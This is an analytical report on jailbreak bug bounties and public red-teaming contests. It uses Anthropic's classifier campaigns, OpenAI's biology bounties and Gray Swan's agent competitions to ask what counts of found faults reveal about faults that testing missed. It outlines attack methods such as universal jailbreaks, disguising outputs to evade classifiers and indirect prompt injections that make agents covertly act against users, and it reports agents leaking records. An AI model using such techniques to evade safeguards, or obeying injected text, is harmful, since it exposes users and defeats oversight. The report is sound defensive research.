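# Jailbreak bug bounties and public red-teaming challenges as measures of the safeguard faults that internal testing missed

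## What are jailbreak bounties and public challenges, and when has a fault escaped?

A jailbreak bug bounty is a programme in which an AI developer pays outsiders for ways of getting past the protections on a language model. A public red-teaming challenge is a contest, open for a limited time to anyone or nearly anyone, in which the organisers award prizes for breaking one or more models. ("Red-teaming" means testing a system by attacking it.) Both practices come from computer security, where companies have long paid independent researchers for finding flaws in software. AI developers adopted them for jailbreaks fairly late. In August 2024 Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Axios that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024).

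Developers also attack their own models before release, using their own staff and automated tools. When an outsider then breaks the model, the break is evidence about what that internal testing missed. We need some definitions and a little arithmetic to tell whether the number of such breaks can also measure how good the testing was, or how many faults are left.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

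A safeguard is any measure that blocks harmful output. One common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Another is the classifier, a smaller automated system that screens what users type or what the model writes and stops the exchange when the content looks dangerous. Developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They also choose how sensitive to make them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which concerns a model the company released in June 2026, describes setting classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin. A wider margin stops more harmful requests but also refuses more legitimate users.

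A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get a user only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock an entire class of dangerous behaviours. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and it expected many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones for Fable 5.

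Universal jailbreaks worry developers most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Anthropic's classifier safeguards, defines one as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. The concern is a non-expert attempting a long technical process, such as making a chemical or biological weapon. The technique has to work reliably because a non-expert cannot check the answers, and it has to work on many different questions because the process has many steps. The answers have to be detailed because textbook generalities are not enough to carry out a procedure.

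A toy calculation shows how much a jailbreak's breadth matters. Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process as a sequence of steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a technique that works 98% of the time, it is about 82%. These results depend heavily on the independence assumption, and a technique that works on one question in a domain probably works on similar questions too. Sharma and colleagues also stress that the model is illustrative. Still, it explains why a developer might treat a technique that works on nearly every question as far more urgent than one that works on a single question.

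Nobody can test "the vast majority of queries", so each programme uses a list of questions instead. In 2024 Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of its questions on biological and chemical safety. "Universal" in a bounty's results therefore means universal over that programme's list. A technique that gets answers to only nine of ten questions may be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that gets all ten, and even the latter may fail on a question outside the list.

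### Three kinds of programme

Some bounties cover safeguards that the developer has not yet deployed, which lets it repair any faults before launch. Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty on its released models through HackerOne, a firm that manages such programmes, when it announced a new initiative in 2024. The initiative gave selected researchers early access to an unreleased safeguard system. Anthropic ran another round on unreleased safeguards the following year, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

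A standing bounty covers deployed safeguards and has no fixed end. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), people apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and can then submit reports at any time. They use a free copy of the company's most advanced model with its live classifiers, and try to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that the company provides. OpenAI (2026) likewise turned a time-limited bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme in July of that year, beginning with its model GPT-5.6. Anthropic's programme overlaps with pre-deployment bounties because it occasionally includes targeted rounds on classifiers that the company still hopes to launch. Anyone reading a total for the programme would therefore need to know which system each report was about.

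Open competitions spread attacks across many models. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for harmful capabilities, runs a series of these competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 public red-teaming competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Gray Swan uses attacks from the competitions in its tests, and its benchmarks of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models. These benchmarks give the chance that a model breaks within one attempt. Outsiders can use that rate to compare systems, but it doesn't show how many separate faults each system has, as a bounty's list of faults would.

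### Past testing, or past release

An escaped fault is a safeguard fault that was present when internal testing ended but that the testing did not find. In ordinary use, "escaped" can mean either that a fault got past the developer's testers or that it reached users. A fault found in a pre-deployment bounty has escaped only in the first sense, because it was caught before release.

In Sharma and colleagues' bounty on a prototype, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The cause was an error in how the team had deployed the system, which let participants receive a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. The developer's earlier checks had presumably missed the error, but it had not reached the public. The prototype refused roughly 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product, so some of its faults might never have reached the public even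 without the bounty.

Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, is one case of a jailbreak found after release. Within days the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the start of July. Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor and a borderline case for the safeguards, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, though others could check its comparison with the weaker models. The event alone doesn't settle whether a tally of escaped faults should count it as a serious failure, a trivial one or no fault at all.

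When an outsider finds a fault, that also does not prove internal testing missed it. The developer may have known about the fault and released the model anyway, which is plausible for a company that expects many minor jailbreaks. Or the fault may have appeared after testing. Developers retrain classifiers after launch, as Anthropic did in response to the Amazon report, and each change can introduce a new fault. Telling these cases apart requires the developer's internal test records, which outsiders rarely see.

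### From a fault to a count

A fault counts towards a programme's total only if someone searches the part of the system where it lies, finds it and reports it, and the organisers accept the report.

The rules of a bounty or challenge largely determine where people search. OpenAI's 2025 bounty covered only the ChatGPT agent, so it gave hunters no reason to pursue ideas about other OpenAI models. Whether hunters find a fault depends on their skill and time, and on how hard the fault is to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, shows how much that difficulty varied across four models. For the weakest, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. For the two strongest, the researchers found no such universal jailbreak and estimated that developing one would probably cost more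 than $14,000, if one exists at all.

A person who finds a jailbreak can publish it, keep it or sell it instead of reporting it. Anthropic's standing programme forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even one the company has since fixed, which could deter researchers who make their living by publishing. Some reports that are submitted are later rejected or left out of the analysis. Under the rules Axios described in 2024, Anthropic would turn down a flaw that appeared in one specific instance and could not be repeated. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 reports from their analysis as not applicable.

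Put together, these steps give the number of faults that a programme should record on average:

**expected count = sum over all faults of P(found) × P(reported | found) × P(accepted | reported)**

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(found) covers both searching in the right place and succeeding there. The product of the three terms is a fault's detection probability, the chance that the programme finds and records it. The sum holds even if finding one fault makes it easier to find another, because averages add whether or not the events are independent.

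The formula assumes that people can agree on what counts as one fault, which is harder for language models than for ordinary software. A software bug usually sits in an identifiable piece of code, whereas a jailbreak is a way of phrasing things, and small variations on it may all work. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a co-author's research found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. One could count these as hundreds of faults, or as a few weaknesses that can be exploited in hundreds of ways.

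A hypothetical system has exactly two faults. One is easy to find and does little harm, while the other is hard to find and severe.

| Fault | Found | Reported, if found | Accepted, if reported | Expected contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and mild | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Hard and severe | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The expected count is 0.40, and the mild fault accounts for nine-tenths of it, even though the organisers reject half of all reports of the mild fault and no reports of the severe one. Strict acceptance rules cannot make up for how rarely anyone finds the severe fault. If a hundred identical systems each went through such a programme, the organisers could expect to record the mild fault about 36 times and the severe fault about 4 times.

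One reasonable objection is that a fault bounty hunters struggle to find should also be hard for criminals to find, so the count may lean towards the faults that matter in practice. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that needs months of specialist work can score zero on the last measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a draft rating system that scores severity and likelihood separately before combining them, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Separate scores make a count easier to interpret because ease of discovery directly affects the detection probability, while harm does not.

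The objection has some force, but the example still holds. If the severe fault would do 100 times the harm of the mild one, and attackers are exactly as likely as bounty hunters to find each, the expected harm is 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 units from the mild fault and 0.05 × 100 = 5 units from the severe one. The severe fault accounts for about 85% of the expected harm but a tenth of the count. The assumption about attackers is probably generous, because they aren't following any programme's rules about where to look.

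A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. If both faults are present and their detection is treated as independent, the chance that the programme records neither is 0.64 × 0.96, or about 61%. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that the severe fault was as likely to exist as not. If the programme doesn't record it, the observer should still put the chance that it exists at 49%. If the programme's chance of detecting the fault had been 0.80 instead of 0.04, the same result would have lowered that figure to about 17%. The published result would be "no severe fault found" in both cases.

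FAR.AI's researchers reported finding no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models "within the scope of our testing", and they put a price on what might lie beyond that scope. Most reported counts, including zeros, come with less information. For every programme, the question is how much we can infer from its count about the faults that nobody counted.

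## What have Anthropic's classifier bounties found?

Since 2024, Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of a safeguard it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The results are the most complete public series of their kind. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden topics that language models use to generate the classifiers' training examples. In the early versions, one classifier screened the user's message and another screened the model's answer as it was generated.

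### The 2024 bounty on a prototype

Anthropic announced the first of these bounties in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues published the results in January 2025. Anthropic received 800 applications, used a language model to score the written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

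Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the prototype classifiers. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system's design, which most real attackers would lack. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from the same kind of model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average, and the payout rose with the number of questions passed. For most of the programme, participants could also learn which answers had passed and resubmit once.

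Nobody timed the participants, so the researchers estimated their hours from usage logs. They divided the two months into short, equal blocks and counted a block as work if the participant sent at least one query during it. They also asked participants how long they had worked, and chose the block length that best fitted the 69 replies. This gave an estimate of about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract corresponds to the lower end of that interval. Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

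Participants submitted 113 reports. Reviewers marked 17 as not applicable, and the researchers excluded nine that attacked the wrong subject and two that later submissions had replaced, which left 85. None of these answered all ten questions with at least half the unprotected model's detail, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as the unprotected model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because partial breaks also earned money.

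Only four reports passed the hardest question, while more than 30 passed the easiest, so the choice of questions partly explains why no one found a universal jailbreak. The prototype's strictness also helps explain it, since a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic should be hard to break.

### The 128-token error

The deployment error behind the one report that looked universal meant that the bounty's version of the system could cut off an answer up to 128 tokens late, which is very roughly 100 words (a token is a word or a piece of one). The output classifier scores an answer token by token, and the system should cut the answer off as soon as the score passes a set limit.

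This is a clear case of an escaped fault. The error was in the system when Anthropic handed it to participants, and the company presumably didn't know about the leak, since it invited 405 people to attack the system. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed the problem, because that only checks whether the classifier flags dangerous text, not whether the rest of the system then stops it. Finding the leak required someone to use the whole system as an attacker would.

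Because of this case, the bounty should count as having found one apparently universal failure that internal testing missed. Sharma and colleagues attribute the report to the deployment, not the classifiers, and conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker who gets ten answers benefits equally whichever component failed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on later versions of the safeguard, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that one lesson of their work is that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks. They call for testing each system from end to end.

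### The public demo of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack another version of the system, again on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the same post shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who tried but failed to pass it.

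Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did on the sixth and seventh. On 5 February, Anthropic had added prizes of $10,000 for the first to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The prizes may have drawn more effort, but people had also had more time to learn how the system behaved, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

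All four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged only one of the techniques universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and considerably rework the technique for some of the others. The other two teams used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two winners who did not qualify for the advertised ones. The demo therefore produced one, two or four successes, depending on whether the borderline technique and the combinations of separate jailbreaks count.

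Anthropic later checked its scoring and found errors. The automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those on the fourth question. Rerunning the grader properly would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Most of the people affected had tried again. Anthropic regraded the work of the two who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

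Anthropic's post gives no refusal rate for the demo's classifiers, but it reports that an updated version, which the company tested automatically, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That version also concerned chemical weapons, but the demo may have used different settings. The demo's system may have been far more lenient than the prototype, which would have made it easier to break.

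Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, after finding none in 4,720, therefore doesn't show that the safeguard got worse. The two tests used different classifiers and questions. The demo was also open to anyone, and its automated grader gave participants faster feedback than a criminal could expect. In one respect, the demo was a cleaner measurement than a bounty on a live product, because Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the week and all four winners therefore beat the same system.

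### Twenty-one faults in four campaigns

Anthropic kept running bounties as it rebuilt the safeguard. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). That round ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues published results from four campaigns in January 2026. The earliest two used these same models, so they are probably those two programmes. Each campaign had eight questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of them with half the detail of an unprotected model. They measured effort by counting queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a threshold meant to exclude people using the free access for something else.

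The four systems differ in design. The last-generation system had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The exchange classifier checks the answer together with the message that prompted it. In the two-stage cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The production-grade system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a very small detector that monitors the model's internal activity.

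| System | Model | Queries | High-risk faults | Faults per thousand queries | Discovery time | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for the four universal attacks | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for the one universal attack | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average for high-risk faults | 0.036% |
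| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours | 0.050% |

Across the four campaigns, participants found 21 high-risk faults in about 1.7 million queries, or about one per 80,000. The later systems did better without refusing more. All four systems refused fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests, so a company could deploy them, which makes these results more useful than the 2024 result of zero.

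At least five of the 21 attacks were universal in the sense that they answered all eight questions at half detail. Four of these were against the last-generation system and one was against the exchange classifier. Nobody found one in the production-grade system. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack in the bounty answered all eight questions in detail *similar* to an unprotected model's. This is a harder standard for an attack to meet, so some of the five faults in the cascade may have been universal at half detail. (Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that system.)

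Anthropic's own summary of the work instead mentions one universal jailbreak, found by participants in a bounty on the first generation of classifiers. That fits the February demo better than the campaign with four. Cunningham and colleagues describe the system in their campaign as their own implementation of the last-generation design, so the two figures probably refer to different builds.

The discovery times also need care because they are self-reported and cover only successful attacks. The person who broke the production-grade system reported 30 hours of work, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. The total is the relevant figure for a discovery rate because it includes the time of everyone who failed.

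The 100 hours for the exchange classifier is also a single case. Cunningham and colleagues say that the production-grade system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours, so someone must have found the exchange classifier's other high-risk fault in less than 30 hours. With the two times so far apart, neither is a good guide to how hard the system usually was to break.

Queries are an imperfect unit too. In the last campaign, participants sent about 114 an hour. Many of these must have been automated or small variations on an earlier attempt, so the 198,000 queries represent far fewer separate ideas. Trying one idea a thousand times lowers the discovery rate without searching much more of the system.

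The campaigns differed in other ways that could have affected the counts. Before the last two campaigns, Anthropic changed the reward rules and replaced four of the eight questions. The models also differed, though Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The later counts are also very small. One more find in the final campaign would have doubled its rate and put it slightly above the rates for the previous two systems.

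### How the finds changed the next system

Anthropic used the bounties to repair its classifiers as well as to measure how well they worked. In May 2025, it listed its bounty as a standing safeguard alongside the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the queries from the 2024 bounty against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave passing answers to about 16% of them, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer contained what the grader was checking for. Refusal training lowered the figure to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. An improved set of classifiers lowered it further while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues note that this last result may overstate the improvement, because participants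 had designed their attacks for the old system.

The largest design change came from attacks that exploited the use of two separate classifiers. Some successful techniques in the February demo disguised the model's answer so that the output classifier, which saw only that answer, did not recognise it as harmful. Further adversarial testing found two broad kinds of attack, one that scattered a harmful request through innocent material and one that disguised the output. Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the user's message and can therefore recognise some harmful answers that look innocent on their own.

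They also measured how much such attacks degrade the model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may receive much worse advice than the unprotected model would give. The researchers were still worried by the gap between the two lower scores, because it suggests that people could develop other attacks that degrade the answers less.

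Most of the later redesign aimed to reduce computation. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the system it replaced. The two-stage cascade needed much less than that older system, and the production-grade system needs about 3.5% of the computation of the last generation. A campaign on one of these lighter systems is therefore partly a test of whether reducing computation has introduced new vulnerabilities. The cascade's rate of finds was almost identical to the exchange classifier's, which is encouraging, but the two rates rest on only five and two finds respectively.

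Participants' failed attempts are also useful to Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company says it can monitor what approved hackers try on their free copy of the model and train on those attempts. To reduce the risk of this training distorting an automated comparison of probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from participants whose work had never gone into training.

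All this makes it harder to use the series to estimate how many faults remain. Anthropic changed the system between campaigns, partly in response to what people had found, whereas a textbook estimate of hidden faults assumes that people search the same system repeatedly and find fewer new faults each time. The single fault in the production-grade system might have been present in all four versions, or the last redesign might have created it. One way to find out would be to rerun each successful attack against the earlier and later systems and publish how many worked.

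### The programme since January 2026

The standing bounty continued after the four campaigns. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers. This is a substantial search, but outsiders can't calculate a discovery rate because the risk report's description of the programme doesn't include the number of jailbreaks found. Anthropic has withheld some of the surrounding text for safety reasons.

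The risk report gives the top reward as $45,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, but the programme's public page, which Anthropic dated 16 March 2026, gives $35,000. The page may be out of date.

The scope has narrowed since the first bounty. The 2024 announcement covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the standing programme uses only biological questions. This is in line with the risk report, in which Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic and considers chemical weapons less likely to do comparable damage. However, a technique that unlocks only information about chemical weapons, which were the subject of the entire 2025 demo, would no longer add to the count.

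The programme has become broader in another respect. One of its stated aims is to let people report jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic can learn from these reports about faults that its internal testing may have missed, but the people reporting them may have done no searching. If the company ever publishes a total, it would help to list these reports separately from faults that participants discovered themselves.

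Quartz (2026) reported in July, when Fable 5 returned to service, that Anthropic planned a separate programme for cybersecurity. Anthropic has since opened it on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of the model, and published its draft severity scale at the same time. The scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools starts at the bottom level, however many tasks it works on. If Anthropic publishes these grades along with the number of reports, readers will be able to distinguish a few serious failures from many trivial ones.

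## What have OpenAI's bounties and the open competitions found?

OpenAI has run four biology bounties since July 2025, but its announcements give no results. Organisers of the large open competitions report thousands of successful attacks, but it is hard to tell how many different faults those attacks represent.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In each bounty, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and look for a universal jailbreak. The model, the product and the exact task have changed over time.

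| Bounty | In scope | Task | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent only | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions | From 29 July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 only | The same, without triggering moderation | From 16 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only | One prompt that gets answers to five biological questions, without triggering moderation | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
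| Standing private programme | GPT-5.6, then later models | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | From July 2026 |

The first bounty covered a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had already deployed and that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that a prompt must not set off OpenAI's automated screening. A prompt that got all ten answers but set off the screening might therefore have qualified in July but not in September.

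OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had an even narrower scope. It covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have counted. Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk* gives the testing dates. OpenAI announced the standing programme on 9 July, while the GPT-5.5 bounty was still running, and kept both models in scope until 27 July. So many changes would make the four bounties hard to compare even if OpenAI published every report.

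OpenAI publishes a system card for each model, describing how it tested the model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on the day applications opened for the GPT-5.5 bounty, so it could have covered only the two earlier bounties. Its section on biological safeguards instead describes campaigns by expert red-teamers, who got harmful answers from the model itself. A separate classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the final launch configuration blocked all the severe ones it had verified. The section doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the hours the experts worked.

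OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to the summary at the start of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also says there that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks that people report. The summary doesn't give the number of jailbreaks that the search found or that people reported, so readers can't calculate a discovery rate.

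The missing results shouldn't be counted as bounties that nobody won. OpenAI's silence would suggest that nobody won only if the company were more likely to keep quiet about an unbroken safeguard than about a broken one. The opposite seems at least as likely, since an unbroken safeguard is good publicity. Participants in the first three bounties can't publish the results themselves, because their non-disclosure agreements covered all prompts, outputs and findings. OpenAI doubled the top reward in July 2026, which could mean that it had received too few reports or that it had found them useful and wanted more.

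OpenAI sometimes publishes unflattering results from outside testers. It disclosed in the GPT-5.5 card that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. The card contains more information about that test than about either of the two earlier biology bounties.

### A public bounty without jailbreaks

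OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The company refers people who want to work on them to its private campaigns. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

The programme does accept attacks that hijack an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. One such attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time.

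Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but the victims are often different. Someone who jailbreaks a model wants harmful output for themselves, whereas an indirect injection makes an agent act against its own user. The injected action, such as deleting a file or marking an email as read, may be harmless in another context, so classifiers that look for dangerous biology probably wouldn't catch it. Most of the evidence from recent open competitions is about agents, so it is only partly relevant to the safeguards in the biology bounties.

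### The agent challenge of 2025

Gray Swan ran a public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to get it to reveal another patient's information.

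Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. The paper's overall success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because the researchers divided by user sessions, which could presumably include several attempts each. By that measure, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time. The direct attacks are more comparable to those in jailbreak bounties.

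Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour that the organisers targeted. To see how quickly models fail, the researchers selected 4,700 strong attacks from the contest and replayed them against 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke their rules on close to 100%. The 19 models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, and the attacks worked on them too.

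These replays show how quickly a model fails against someone who already has a collection of working attacks. The people who invented the attacks needed many more tries. Both figures are useful, but the replay figure is closer to what a criminal who can copy attacks would need.

Attacks that broke the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses. Participants also reused attacks across tasks. One template, which needed only a new harmful request inserted each time, worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. The 62,000 successes must therefore represent far fewer separate faults.

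### Newer models

Gray Swan then ran a competition on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

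All 13 models failed at least some of the time, but at very different rates. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, but against Opus in only 13. Counting the scenarios in which a model failed was therefore enough to separate the strongest from the weakest, unlike in the 2025 challenge. The two contests used different scenarios and rules, so the results can't be used to measure how much models improved between them.

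The number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. This does not establish that many faults remained undiscovered, because participants could keep reusing a technique that worked. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so changing one word was enough to make a new entry. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

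The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A successful attack on a strong model is therefore evidence that many models are vulnerable, but one on a weak model may be almost no evidence about the strong ones.

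An attack did not always work again, even on the model it had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was at least 50%. This inconsistency makes it harder to classify a fault as simply present or absent. A rule like OpenAI's, which requires an attack to work half the time, would also exclude some attacks that succeeded in the contest.

Gray Swan has continued to run the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a Reflection AI model, lists rounds in every quarter from late 2025, most recently in August 2026. It also describes Gray Swan's autumn contest.

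The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondary source, reports results for some newer models on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If those figures are right, the success rates for two models from the summer of 2026 differed by a factor of ten. A low score on a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence than a low score in a live contest, because nobody is adapting the attacks to the model.

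In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, its contest platform, with a new competition offering $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants attack production harnesses, the software that developers put around a model to turn it into a working agent. This should make the contest more like a bounty on a real product. That matters because the most serious failure in Anthropic's 2024 bounty came from the system around the classifiers.

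Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that when the Arena opened in September 2024, clever red-teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and that some open-source models lasted only minutes. He said that developers had since made their models substantially more robust, and that attacking agents now takes more technical skill. If he is right, fewer successful attacks could reflect stronger models, a smaller pool of capable attackers, or both.

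### Two contests at opposite extremes

HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs security training exercises, held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the first task, but only 34% solved the last.

The 98% leaves out anyone who tried the first task, failed and gave up, because Bozdemir and colleagues defined an active player as someone who had solved at least one task. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last. Many registrants may never have tried the first task, so the success rate among those who did probably lies between 42% and 98%.

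The organisers built these tasks to be solvable, so the solve rates reflect the players and the difficulty of the puzzles more than any commercial model's safeguards. Still, some teams solved the last task without using a feature that the organisers had built into it, which shows that people who deliberately design a way into a system can overlook others.

At the other extreme, a press release from Stormrae (2026), a company that runs public tests of AI systems, describes an open contest to talk an AI agent into handing over cryptocurrency. By the company's count, 14,959 participants sent 64,526 prompts and only five succeeded. Opening a contest to everyone evidently doesn't guarantee many finds. But participants sent only about four prompts each on average, so the low success rate may be due as much to a shallow search as to a strong defence.

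### What common and rare finds measure

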